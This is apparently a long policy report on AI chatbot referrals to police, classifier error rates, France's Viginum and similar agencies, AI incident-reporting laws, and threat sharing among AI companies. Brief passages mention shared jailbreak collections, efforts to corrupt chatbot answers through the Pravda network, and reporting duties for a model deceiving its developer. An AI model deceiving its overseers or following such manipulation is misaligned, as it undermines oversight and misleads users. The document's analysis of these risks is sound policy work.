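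The rules differ when the police ask the company for data. OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or warrant before it gives US agencies basic account information, and a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over conversations. It usually tells the user first. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, it may disclose data without a subpoena, court order or warrant. A referral relies on the same idea, except that the company itself decides there is an emergency and no judge sees the evidence beforehand.

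Other large companies reserve the right to act in emergencies. Google has long told users that it may give a government agency information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta has long said that it works with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm. Neither statement specifies who makes this judgement or how often.

OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country, and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases.

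In one of them, a Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers in chats over two months. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. This is a serious objection because the replies can show whether a user was planning, role-playing or following the chatbot's lead. The timing is also a problem for OpenAI. Counting back 54 days puts the arrest around 20 June, so the referral was not one of the 200.

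The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to any particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals by country, how many led the police to find a real plan, and how many were mistaken.

### Why a good classifier still flags mostly innocent people

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A classifier catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Staff then read every flagged conversation. They keep the flag on 95 percent of the real planners and wrongly keep it on 0.1 percent of the other flagged users.

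| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share who are planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | One in a million |
| After the classifier | 900 | About 1,000,000 | One in about 1,100 |
| After human review | 855 | About 1,000 | 46 percent |

If the company sent the classifier's flags straight to the police, officers would have to find 900 people among a million and would soon stop reading them. After human review, nearly half the referrals are right, which makes them good tips by most standards. At ten minutes a conversation, that review takes the company about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people.

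About a million innocent users also have a stranger read conversations they thought were private. Around 1,000 may get a visit from police who think the person might be armed. Still, 145 planners go unreported, because the classifier missed 100 and the reviewers dismissed 45.

These results depend heavily on the reviewers' error rate. Reviewers read the same alarming words that misled the software, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If they wrongly kept 1 percent of the innocent users, the police would receive 10,000 innocent names along with the same 855 planners, and about one referral in 13 would be correct. The error rate could easily rise that high after a massacre, when reviewers would be afraid of dismissing the next attacker.

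Most people who plan violence never carry it out, which further weakens the case for referral. Suppose 5 percent of the planners would go ahead, and the police stop half of the attacks they hear about. The 855 correct referrals would then prevent about 21 attacks, with 47 innocent people referred for each attack prevented. With the careless reviewers, that number rises to about 470. Referring 47 innocent people to prevent one attack seems well justified if a police visit is a calm conversation on a doorstep, but much less so if officers arrive with guns drawn.

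OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter would come to about 800 a year, fewer than half of the hypothetical company's 1,855. The lower number could mean that OpenAI's reviewers are careful or that they miss many planners. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without knowing the outcomes.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

In the United States, a law that forced AI companies to look for violent users could make the evidence they found unusable in court.

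The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and the police usually need a warrant to read private messages. The amendment does not restrain private parties. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents, who looked inside without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the agents had only repeated the employees' search. Under this private-search doctrine, the police may repeat a private search but not go beyond it. An AI company that monitors users for its own reasons and then calls the police is in the same position as Federal Express.

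The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches apply to a private party once it acts as the government's agent. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules on testing railway workers for drugs and alcohol. Some of the rules permitted tests without requiring them, but the Supreme Court still treated those tests as government searches because officials had removed the legal barriers to them and made plain that they wanted the results. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable for rail safety, but a court might not find it reasonable for software to read everyone's private conversations.

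If Congress ordered AI companies to scan chats for violent plans, a defendant could therefore argue that the company had searched on the government's behalf without a warrant. A judge who agreed could exclude the chats, and perhaps any weapons police found because of them. Officers could still warn a school, or enter a house without a warrant in an emergency, so they might stop the attack even if the prosecution later failed. Informal pressure from US officials raises the same risk, though a threat from a Canadian minister would not make a company an agent of the US government.

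### A reporting duty in practice

American law already addresses this problem for images of child sexual abuse. Online services must report apparent cases they know about to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a largely government-funded non-profit. A service that knowingly fails to report can face heavy fines, but the law does not require services to look for such images. Courts have relied on this distinction between reporting and searching when defendants claimed that a company's scanning was a government search, and have generally found that companies scan for their own reasons.

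In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the email provider AOL used a filter that compared the hashes of attachments with those of known abuse images. The filter matched one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman, and AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC without opening it. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and all four attachments. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a governmental body or at least the government's agent. It also held that the analyst's search had gone further than AOL's, because the other three attachments might have been innocent private pictures. A later panel still allowed the evidence because it found that the analyst had acted in good faith.

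Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether an officer may open a file when only software at the company has checked it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), one court ruled that an officer may not, and threw out a conviction that rested on images no Google employee had viewed. A company is therefore safest having an employee view the file before reporting it. For an AI company, protecting the evidence this way requires more employees to read more private conversations.

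The number of reports also strains the system, with the CyberTipline receiving about 36 million in 2023. Shelby Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2024 that police struggled to pick out the urgent ones, partly because many reports lacked basic information. OpenAI's reports to the CyberTipline rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI says in *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) that it works with NCMEC and the police to improve detection and reporting. In November 2026 it released a new detection tool and announced support for investigators, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

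Mistakes hurt people even when companies report suspected child abuse images. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, The New York Times reported.

A duty to report violent plans would be harder to apply than a duty to report child sexual abuse images. Possessing such an image is a crime, and a match with a known image is strong evidence of it. Talking about violence is usually legal, and novelists, history students, gamers and angry people do it every day, so a reviewer has to judge what the person intends.

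Penalties would make that judgement worse. If a company risked a fine for each missed attacker but nothing for a mistaken referral, it would refer nearly everyone it was unsure about. The Canadian lawsuits already create a similar incentive, because more than 30 claims accuse OpenAI of staying silent, while a wrongly referred user may never learn enough to sue.

### What referrals cost and what they prevent

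OpenAI defended its caution after the shooting partly by pointing to the distress a police visit can cause. Some of the people most at risk of one are asking for help. A new mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have horrifying, unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby, with no wish to act on them. She may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor, but if she believes a stranger will read her words and call the police, she may tell nobody.

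Psychotherapists have faced this conflict for fifty years. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Many states then passed laws on therapists' duty to warn. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states and estimated that making this duty mandatory had raised homicides by about 5 percent, possibly because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One statistical study cannot settle the question, and people may be less guarded with a chatbot than with a therapist. Still, the result suggests that a reporting duty can lead to some deaths even if it prevents others.

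Governments can also use an emergency reporting channel for political purposes. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security sent Meta subpoenas, which no judge had reviewed, demanding the names behind Instagram accounts that tracked immigration raids. The department withdrew some of the subpoenas after the account holders went to court. An official who wanted to know which chatbot users had talked about confronting immigration officers could describe them all as potentially violent. Police in some other countries treat organising a protest as a violent plot, and a company that referred users to them would help jail dissidents. OpenAI says it answers legal demands only in line with international human rights principles, and it would need to apply the same test to referrals it makes on its own initiative.

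These drawbacks have to be weighed against the eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge and the attacks that earlier referrals may have stopped. Concerns about privacy and politics are strongest against automatic reporting and a low threshold, and weak against telling the police about a user who has a gun and a grievance and has named a school. Users like Van Rootselaar, who in June 2025 appeared alarming but had no known plan, fall in between.

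Requiring imminent danger was the wrong test for her, because reviewers had to predict when the harm would happen. Under a better rule, they would first judge whether a threat is credible and how many people it could harm, then use its timing to decide whom to tell and how fast. American law may limit such reports. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars online services from volunteering the contents of messages to the government, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, but if it does, a company that referred a distant threat to the police could be violating it.

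That law does not stop a company from ending a conversation, and there are other steps a company can take without contacting the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats that fixate on harming someone, and OpenAI may pause accounts when this happens repeatedly. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A parent can be the wrong person to tell, and a teenager can avoid linking the accounts. But Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI closed her account, and her mother, whom she later killed, held a firearms licence.

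## What can other governments and US states do?

Governments can look for hostile activity themselves, as France does, or require AI companies to report it, as California and the European Union now do. Either approach would make them less dependent on private decisions like the one in June 2025, when OpenAI alone decided whether to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar.

Americans can also benefit from foreign agencies' findings. On 11 June 2026 Viginum, the French government's service for detecting foreign digital interference, described an operation against candidates in France's local elections. Its head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said the same method seemed to have been used in Angola, Togo and Scotland, and in New York's 2025 city elections, as Stargardter (2026) reported for Reuters.

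### How Viginum works

France created Viginum by decree in July 2021, within the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister. It had 56 staff at the end of 2024. Its report for that year (Viginum, 2025) lists four conditions for foreign digital interference. The content must be plainly false or misleading. Someone must spread it, or intend to, by artificial or automated means, deliberately and on a massive scale. A foreign state or other foreign body must be involved. The operation must also threaten the nation's fundamental interests. The invented operation against Ellen Marsh would probably meet these conditions, though officials might argue over whether 60 personas count as massive.

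These conditions exclude foreigners who campaign openly. Nicolas Roche, who runs the secretariat, told deputies at a closed hearing in April that Trump's allies in the United States rarely meet them, because someone with 60 million followers has no need to hide. Jérémie Iordanoff, a Green deputy, objected at the same hearing that open influence can change votes just as covert interference can (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 58*, 2026). He is right about the effect, but the exclusion keeps the agency from judging opinions that people express under their own names.

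A second decree, in December 2021, let Viginum collect personal data, but only from public content on a published list of 16 platforms that each had more than five million monthly visitors in France. Staff could not enter closed groups, read private messages or use facial recognition, and they had to delete the data within four months. In early 2026 the government dropped the five-million threshold, because some operations start on tiny platforms, and let the agency keep data slightly longer.

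France's data-protection authority approved those changes, and in return the government gave more supervisory power to Viginum's ethics and scientific committee. At the end of 2024 the committee had eight members, including a senior administrative judge, a magistrate, a diplomat and two journalists. It receives every analysis Viginum writes, can make recommendations and publishes an annual report. Its weakness is that it sits under the same official who oversees Viginum.

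The founders also sought political support, consulting leading parliamentarians of all political leanings before creating the service, according to an official report published by Vie publique. Five years later, at the hearing, a deputy from the far-right National Rally called Viginum an essential tool, provided it stayed independent. No comparable agreement protected CISA's work on false information.

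Viginum tells platforms which accounts look fake, and the platforms decide whether those accounts break their rules. It cannot order removals. This resembles CISA's switchboarding, except that CISA forwarded complaints about the content of posts, while Viginum reports how accounts behave. During elections Viginum also publishes its findings, and Roche thought the threat of public embarrassment made platforms act faster.

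It has found an even simpler remedy for fake websites. Since the summer of 2025, a network run by John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia, has set up nearly 120 imitation local news sites in France. Most of their content was harmless, with occasional attacks on the government or a mayor. Viginum reported the sites to AFNIC, the association that manages addresses ending in .fr, and AFNIC asked the registered owners to confirm their identities. In 99 percent of cases nobody answered, and AFNIC suspended the sites. The process took about six days, and no official had to decide whether an article was true. This remedy works only for addresses that AFNIC manages, so an operator can avoid it by choosing another ending.

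### The test of the 2026 local elections

In January 2026 France set up a network to protect elections, which brought Viginum and the interior ministry together with independent bodies such as the media regulator. From early February it met weekly and published a bulletin every Friday on what Viginum had or had not found. Roche said that finding nothing was useful information too.

Viginum identified four operations aimed at the municipal elections of 15 and 22 March. The Russia-linked group Storm-1516 cloned the campaign website of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris. Another pro-Russian group, Matryoshka, forged news reports in the names of outlets such as *Le Monde*. A newly discovered network used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites to spread divisive content. The fourth operation, which Viginum named Rokh Solis, attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise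 (LFI) and several of its candidates.

Anne-Sophie Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, described the evidence on Rokh Solis to Pédech in *Ingérences numériques étrangères* (2026). Some websites had Hebrew characters in their metadata, and some social media accounts were located in Israel. Viginum thought the operation might share features with the work of Blackcore, an Israeli company that sells online influence. Viginum works only from open sources, so it could not find out who, if anyone, had hired Blackcore.

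LFI accused the authorities of protecting an ally. At the April hearing, its deputy Arnaud Le Gall complained that officials had named the Russian group behind the attack on Bournazel but nobody behind the attacks on his colleagues. In May, Reuters revealed that French authorities suspected Blackcore. According to Mediacités' *L'État renâclerait à faire la lumière sur les ingérences israéliennes* (2026), François Piquemal, an LFI deputy targeted by the operation, told the interior minister in parliament that officials had redacted and shelved the report. Reuters reported that the minister, Laurent Nuñez, replied that prosecutors were investigating and promised to release the report in full. Viginum published its account 81 days after the second round of voting.

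Officials had a plausible explanation for the delay. Brillant said his staff can link an operation to a familiar group in six hours but may need two and a half months if the group is new. Viginum also stops once it has described an operation and leaves formal attribution to the intelligence services, which can collect secret evidence. Still, when the government says nothing, voters cannot tell whether the investigation is slow or the government is reluctant to speak. Roche, a cabinet appointee, chaired the election network and told deputies that its independence was an open question for the 2027 presidential election.

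The National Rally had the opposite complaint. One of its deputies, Sylvie Josserand, cited a 2025 Viginum report that put false information at 0.16 percent of the time the French spend on media, and asked whether such a small share justified the EU's new controls. Dhiver said that none of the four operations had spread much beyond the operators' own accounts and sites. Brillant could not point to a reliable way of measuring whether such campaigns change behaviour. He thought an Azerbaijani operation in New Caledonia had probably hardened some independence leaders' positions, though he offered no proof. Its posts got only a few dozen views.

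Viginum's totals are also hard to interpret. Brillant told deputies that it had detected around 300 interference operations in 2024, but its annual report lists 259 suspicious phenomena, 174 of which it linked to foreign interference. In October 2026 Nuñez said that about a hundred digital operations had targeted the presidential election since the summer, as David reported in *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d'opérations » numériques d'ingérences étrangères* (2026). Nobody can compare that number with the earlier ones without a published definition of what he counted.

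The government has given Viginum more money, according to Paquette's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026), and has also responded with a bill. The July version would increase penalties for people who spread false information around elections (LCP, *Présidentielle 2027*, 2026). On 1 December, the bill's rapporteur in parliament still wanted to add rules on private loans to political parties, according to La Lettre's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026). Heavier penalties carry a risk for Viginum, which has kept its support partly by studying fake accounts and not judging whether opinions are true. If its reports regularly lead to prosecutions over what people said, that distinction will be harder to maintain.

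### What Viginum can see of AI

Brillant said that since mid-2024 Viginum had increasingly documented AI in the operations it studies. Operators use it to make funny images that people share along with a political message. They also use it to vary when fake accounts post, because mechanically regular posting makes the accounts easy to identify. He expected that AI would eventually let operators flood a debate in several languages at once.

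Roche worried more about operators who corrupt what chatbots tell people. In February 2024 Viginum exposed 193 websites that copied pro-Russian material in bulk, and traced them to a web company in Crimea. The sites were an early version of the Pravda network, whose claims NewsGuard later tested on chatbots. Viginum now has an AI laboratory, and in early 2025 it published the code for a tool that runs a video through half a dozen deepfake detectors. Brillant called the tool imperfect but said South Korean organisations had since improved it.

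Viginum still sees what AI produces but not the prompts behind it. Even social platforms share little with the agency. Only TikTok and Google's YouTube had given it access through their data interfaces, and only to advertising. In its February 2026 strategy against information manipulation, the French government said it wanted to involve AI services in protecting public debate, but Viginum has no power to demand a company's chat logs.

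### Sweden, the European Union and Canada

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency opened in January 2022, more than a decade after the country closed a Cold War body with a similar purpose. It identifies foreign campaigns, advises public authorities and trains people to resist manipulation. Before the 2022 election it ran a public campaign called "Don't be fooled". Critics feared that the state would decide what is true, so the agency's mandate covers foreign campaigns but not Swedes' own opinions. Roche considered the Swedish model the most developed and the closest to France's. Laetitia Saint-Paul, a French deputy, observed that Swedes know their agency far better than the French know Viginum.

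The EU's diplomatic service has monitored Russian propaganda since 2015, and its record shows the risks of having an agency judge content. In 2018 its website EUvsDisinfo listed articles from Dutch news outlets as disinformation. The outlets sued, the service withdrew the entries, and the Dutch parliament called for the site to close. Two years later The New York Times reported that the service had softened a report on Chinese disinformation after complaints from Beijing. The service denied giving in to pressure, but diplomats who report on governments they negotiate with will face that suspicion. Its recent reports focus on deceptive behaviour, an approach the FIMI-ISAC's members share.

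In February 2026 the European Commission opened a European Centre for Democratic Resilience. Five months later it had five or six staff, no clear plan and no tangible results, according to the French Sénat's *Bouclier européen de la démocratie* (2026), a summary of a Senate report. France had helped to keep it weak. Brillant told deputies that his government had insisted the centre should not monitor public debate in member states because that was a matter of national security. The Sénat also wanted it to coordinate national agencies, not replace them. But countries without an agency get little from coordination, and EUalive's *Germany is exposed to sharper Russian disinformation* (2026) pointed out in October that even Germany lacks a French-style defence.

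Canada separates the people who detect interference from those who decide whether to warn voters. Since 2019 a panel of five senior civil servants, led by the head of the civil service, has made that decision during election campaigns. Intelligence agencies and the federal police brief the panel, which can warn the public if it agrees that an incident threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. Ministers stay out of the decision, so a government cannot easily time a warning to help its own candidates.

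Because the threshold was high, the panel issued no warnings in 2019 or 2021. In 2021 false claims about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament, circulated on the Chinese messaging service WeChat after he proposed a register of foreign agents. He lost his seat. Leaked intelligence later caused a scandal, and a public inquiry under the judge Marie-Josée Hogue examined both elections. She found that interference had not changed which party governed but might have affected a few local races. She also criticised the government for telling the public too little.

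During Canada's 2025 election campaign, officials briefed reporters every week. They disclosed a WeChat operation about Prime Minister Mark Carney, which they tied to the Chinese Communist Party, without claiming that it threatened the whole election. Roche said France had adopted its early start, regular meetings and transparency from the Canadians. A regular bulletin lets officials speak without first deciding that a crisis exists, and it gives each announcement less political weight. It would also suit a race like Marsh's, which matters greatly to one state but could never threaten a national election by itself.

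### Laws that make AI companies report

AI companies hold the prompts that these agencies cannot see, and three recent laws require them to report incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply.

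| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Deaths or injuries from stolen model files or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same as California | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
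| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services; any suitable authority in an emergency | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The California law covers very little misuse by users. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025 would not have qualified, since people approved each stage and no known damage came near the threshold. The eight deaths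 in Tumbler Ridge would not have qualified either, and neither would any influence operation described so far.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition, which included unauthorised use of a model if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. That might have covered a hacker whose methods could be scaled up, even if he had done little damage so far. The final law uses a narrower definition close to California's.

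The European rules cover more ordinary misuse because they include harm that a model causes indirectly. If a chatbot helped someone in Lyon plan a killing, its developer might have to file a first report within ten days of learning of a link between the chatbot and the death. The code's deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The rules fit influence operations poorly, since a fake comment doesn't cause a death and rarely breaches a specific law on fundamental rights. Companies that reject the code, as Meta did, must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" but have more room to argue about what that means.

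All these deadlines start only when a company learns or has reason to believe that something happened, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. The European code partly addresses this by asking companies to follow outside sources such as police and media reports. The Fourth Amendment's limits on compelled searches give American lawmakers less room to require closer monitoring.

The public will learn little from the reports. California exempts them from its public-records law, and its emergency office must publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. As of December 2026, New York's reporting duty had not begun. The European rules protect companies' confidential information and do not require the AI Office to publish individual reports. A county clerk would hear of an attack through these laws only if the agency that received the report chose to pass on a warning.

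Federal officials have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump signed an order that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress steps in. But the threat probably discourages states from widening the definitions. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

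A state that required reports on political manipulation would also face a constitutional obstacle. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as disinformation, ruling that this was probably unconstitutional compelled speech. A law that required only facts about deceptive accounts, described the way Viginum describes them, would have a better chance of being upheld.

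### What American states can and cannot replace

States have substitutes for much of CISA's technical help. Since 2018, Illinois has employed "cyber navigators" who visit county election offices, find weaknesses and help fix them, and several other states have copied the idea. Some governors have assigned National Guard cyber units to elections. Texas created a Cyber Command in 2025 with $135 million, though its task is to protect state and local government in general. These services add to the private testing that Minnesota bought and the memberships that other states now pay for. They depend on state budgets, so the counties that most need help may be in states that don't fund it.

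States can also look for false claims about voting. California's Office of Elections Cybersecurity, created in 2018, reported posts to Twitter in 2020, including one in which the lawyer Rogan O'Handley said the state's elections were fraudulent. Twitter labelled the post and later suspended his account. He sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled against him because Twitter had acted under its own rules. The practice was therefore lawful, but officials were reporting a critic of elections they ran. A state that copied Viginum would do better to leave such posts alone and report only fake accounts and cloned websites.

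No state has the staff, legal authority or foreign partners to collect secret intelligence abroad, which investigators may need to trace an attack to a particular office in Moscow. Federal law governs how agencies collect it. In July 2016, staff at the Illinois State Board of Elections noticed unusual activity on the voter registration system, found an intruder and closed the hole. They could see what the intruder had done to their server but could not tell who he was. Two years later, a federal indictment named officers of Russian military intelligence.

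State officials cannot get around this by asking for access to classified intelligence, because the federal government grants security clearances and its agencies decide what cleared officials can read. Federal agencies have been slow even when they wanted to help. The Department of Homeland Security did not tell 21 states until September 2017 that Russian hackers had targeted their systems before the 2016 election.

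Viginum's reports are useful to states because they use open sources. A county clerk can read them without a clearance, and a state analyst can check whether the same accounts are active in their state. But Viginum's job is to protect France, and it reported on New York only because the operators had also attacked French candidates.

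## Who combines what the separate monitors see?

Viginum learned of the operation in New York only because the same operators had also attacked candidates in France. Other discoveries also passed from one monitor to another partly by chance. Anthropic, for instance, first heard about the Russian-run radio network in the Central African Republic from outside investigators. Fragmentation is the division of evidence and duties among bodies that do not combine them, and a small calculation shows its effect.

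### Noticing an operation and naming the culprit

Suppose an operation like the one against Ellen Marsh leaves traces with an AI company, a social platform, a security firm and a state, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing its trace, independently of the others. The chance that all four miss the operation is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so at least one notices it 76 percent of the time.

Naming the culprit takes more than noticing the operation. In the Marsh case, the chatbot logs showed the work and the intercepted message showed the payment, and neither was enough alone. Suppose attribution requires someone to join two traces. Two or more holders notice the operation 35 percent of the time. If they share what they have one time in five, someone names the culprit in 0.35 × 0.2, or 7 percent, of operations. For each culprit named, there are about ten other operations that at least one holder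 notices but no one attributes.

| Arrangement | Someone notices | Someone names the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Four holders, sharing one time in five | 76% | 7% |
| Eight holders, sharing one time in five | 94% | 15% |
| Four holders, always sharing | 76% | 35% |
| Four holders with a common blind spot, sharing one time in five | 49% | 8% |
| Eight holders with the same blind spot, sharing one time in five | 50% | 10% |

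Adding monitors mainly helps with noticing traces. If monitors share what they see only one time in five, they identify no more than 20 percent of culprits, no matter how many monitors there are. More sharing would mainly help them understand what they have already noticed, since they can't share a trace that nobody has seen. In practice, a tip also prompts other holders of traces to look, so sharing would improve noticing a little too.

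The last two rows assume that half of all operations are invisible to every holder. Their operators might run an open-weight model on their own computers, post in private groups and choose victims who have no security firm. Each holder notices 60 percent of the other half, so its overall rate is still 30 percent. Doubling the number of monitors now adds one percentage point, because the new monitors can see only the same half of operations as the others. Naming improves slightly, since an operation that one holder can see is now more likely to be visible to several. Neither figure can exceed 50 percent, however many monitors there are and however much they share.

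The inputs to this example are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of sharing. If each pair of holders decided separately whether to share, the chance of naming the culprit would rise from 7 percent to about 10. People keep proposing a center because it requires fewer agreements. Four holders need six two-way agreements to cover every pair, and ten need 45, while a center needs only one with each holder. But a center can join two traces only if both holders send them in. If each of the four holders passes on half of what it notices, the center can name the culprit 11 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent if they send everything.

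### What AI companies tell one another

AI companies already run their own exchange. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary deal that all the members had signed by March 2025. They agreed to share information about flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks, and about attempts to break into or manipulate the models. The deal also covers findings about abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill with biological weapons.

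The Frontier Model Forum said in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that its members had exchanged information on security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures, and that it had used this material to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either research or an attack. It gave no count of exchanges or of attacks stopped. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, had called the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

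The members' best-known joint detection work protects their own products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, gave a security reason for this work in his 4 June testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). He argued that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copy's developer then releases the files, no company can monitor how people use it.

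The agreement does little for a case like Marsh's. Its definition of a threat covers attacks on AI models, but the people attacking Marsh were paying customers who used a chatbot as intended and lied to voters with its output. "Stop News", the Russian operation that moved between several companies' tools, would fall outside the definition for the same reason. The Forum did help alert researchers at other member firms to OpenAI's published threat reports. Companies can also make separate agreements with one another, which is how Anthropic shared its indicators from the Chinese espionage campaign.

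Competition law also limits what rivals can tell each other. Suppose one company wrongly bans a translation business as a front for scammers and passes its name to five competitors, who close its accounts the same afternoon. The business loses access to most of the leading models because of one analyst's mistake. It could plausibly claim that the companies organised a boycott, which US antitrust law can forbid.

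In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to technical material such as indicators, which does not include a shared list of banned customers. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what competitors may share and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government.

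Export controls may also discourage labs from sharing what they find. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she points out that a lab could face civil penalties and criminal liability for passing on findings that help someone make such weapons. A company that discovers its model is good at improving a nerve agent may therefore find it safer to tell nobody.

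Reporting laws could also discourage sharing. In its slides for NIST's May workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum warns officials against designing information-sharing systems that trigger reporting duties by accident. If consulting a competitor started a 72-hour reporting deadline, companies would consult fewer competitors. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

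### The playbook and the planned AI center

The federal government began with CISA, which published a playbook in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, for voluntarily sharing information about security incidents and flaws involving AI systems. CISA developed it with AI companies and foreign partners, partly through two tabletop exercises in 2024. The playbook contains checklists of what companies should report and explains how CISA would check the information and pass it on. The plan assumed that CISA would have enough staff to receive the reports.

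CISA then lost about a third of its staff. By May 2026, the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with, according to an industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). But the source said the remaining employees, including acting director Nick Andersen, were experienced.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for an ISAC devoted to AI. It gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC organised around a technology rather than an industry. AI companies could use it to share information about threats with each other and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals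 or power companies.

Seven months later, in February 2026, the center was still in development. Andersen, then CISA's cybersecurity chief, said that a memo was making its way through the agencies and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials did not want to duplicate groups that companies already had. Andersen also hoped to design the center well enough that the industry would not feel a need for a separate group later. When he spoke, the Frontier Model Forum's members had already been sharing information for most of a year.

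### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 moved the work to other agencies. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks that same day, though the Treasury had played little part in AI policy before then. Horizon also relays reports that the White House cyber director's office led much of the drafting of the order that followed.

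Trump signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The final order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse was to prevent duplicate software scans, confirm the flaws found and decide which patches should go out first.

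Volunteers such as curl's maintainer could benefit from such a filter. In mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline, the White House announced a coordination group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about flaws and avoid duplicating work. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes makers of open-source models, though Sean Cairncross, the cyber director, did not name them.

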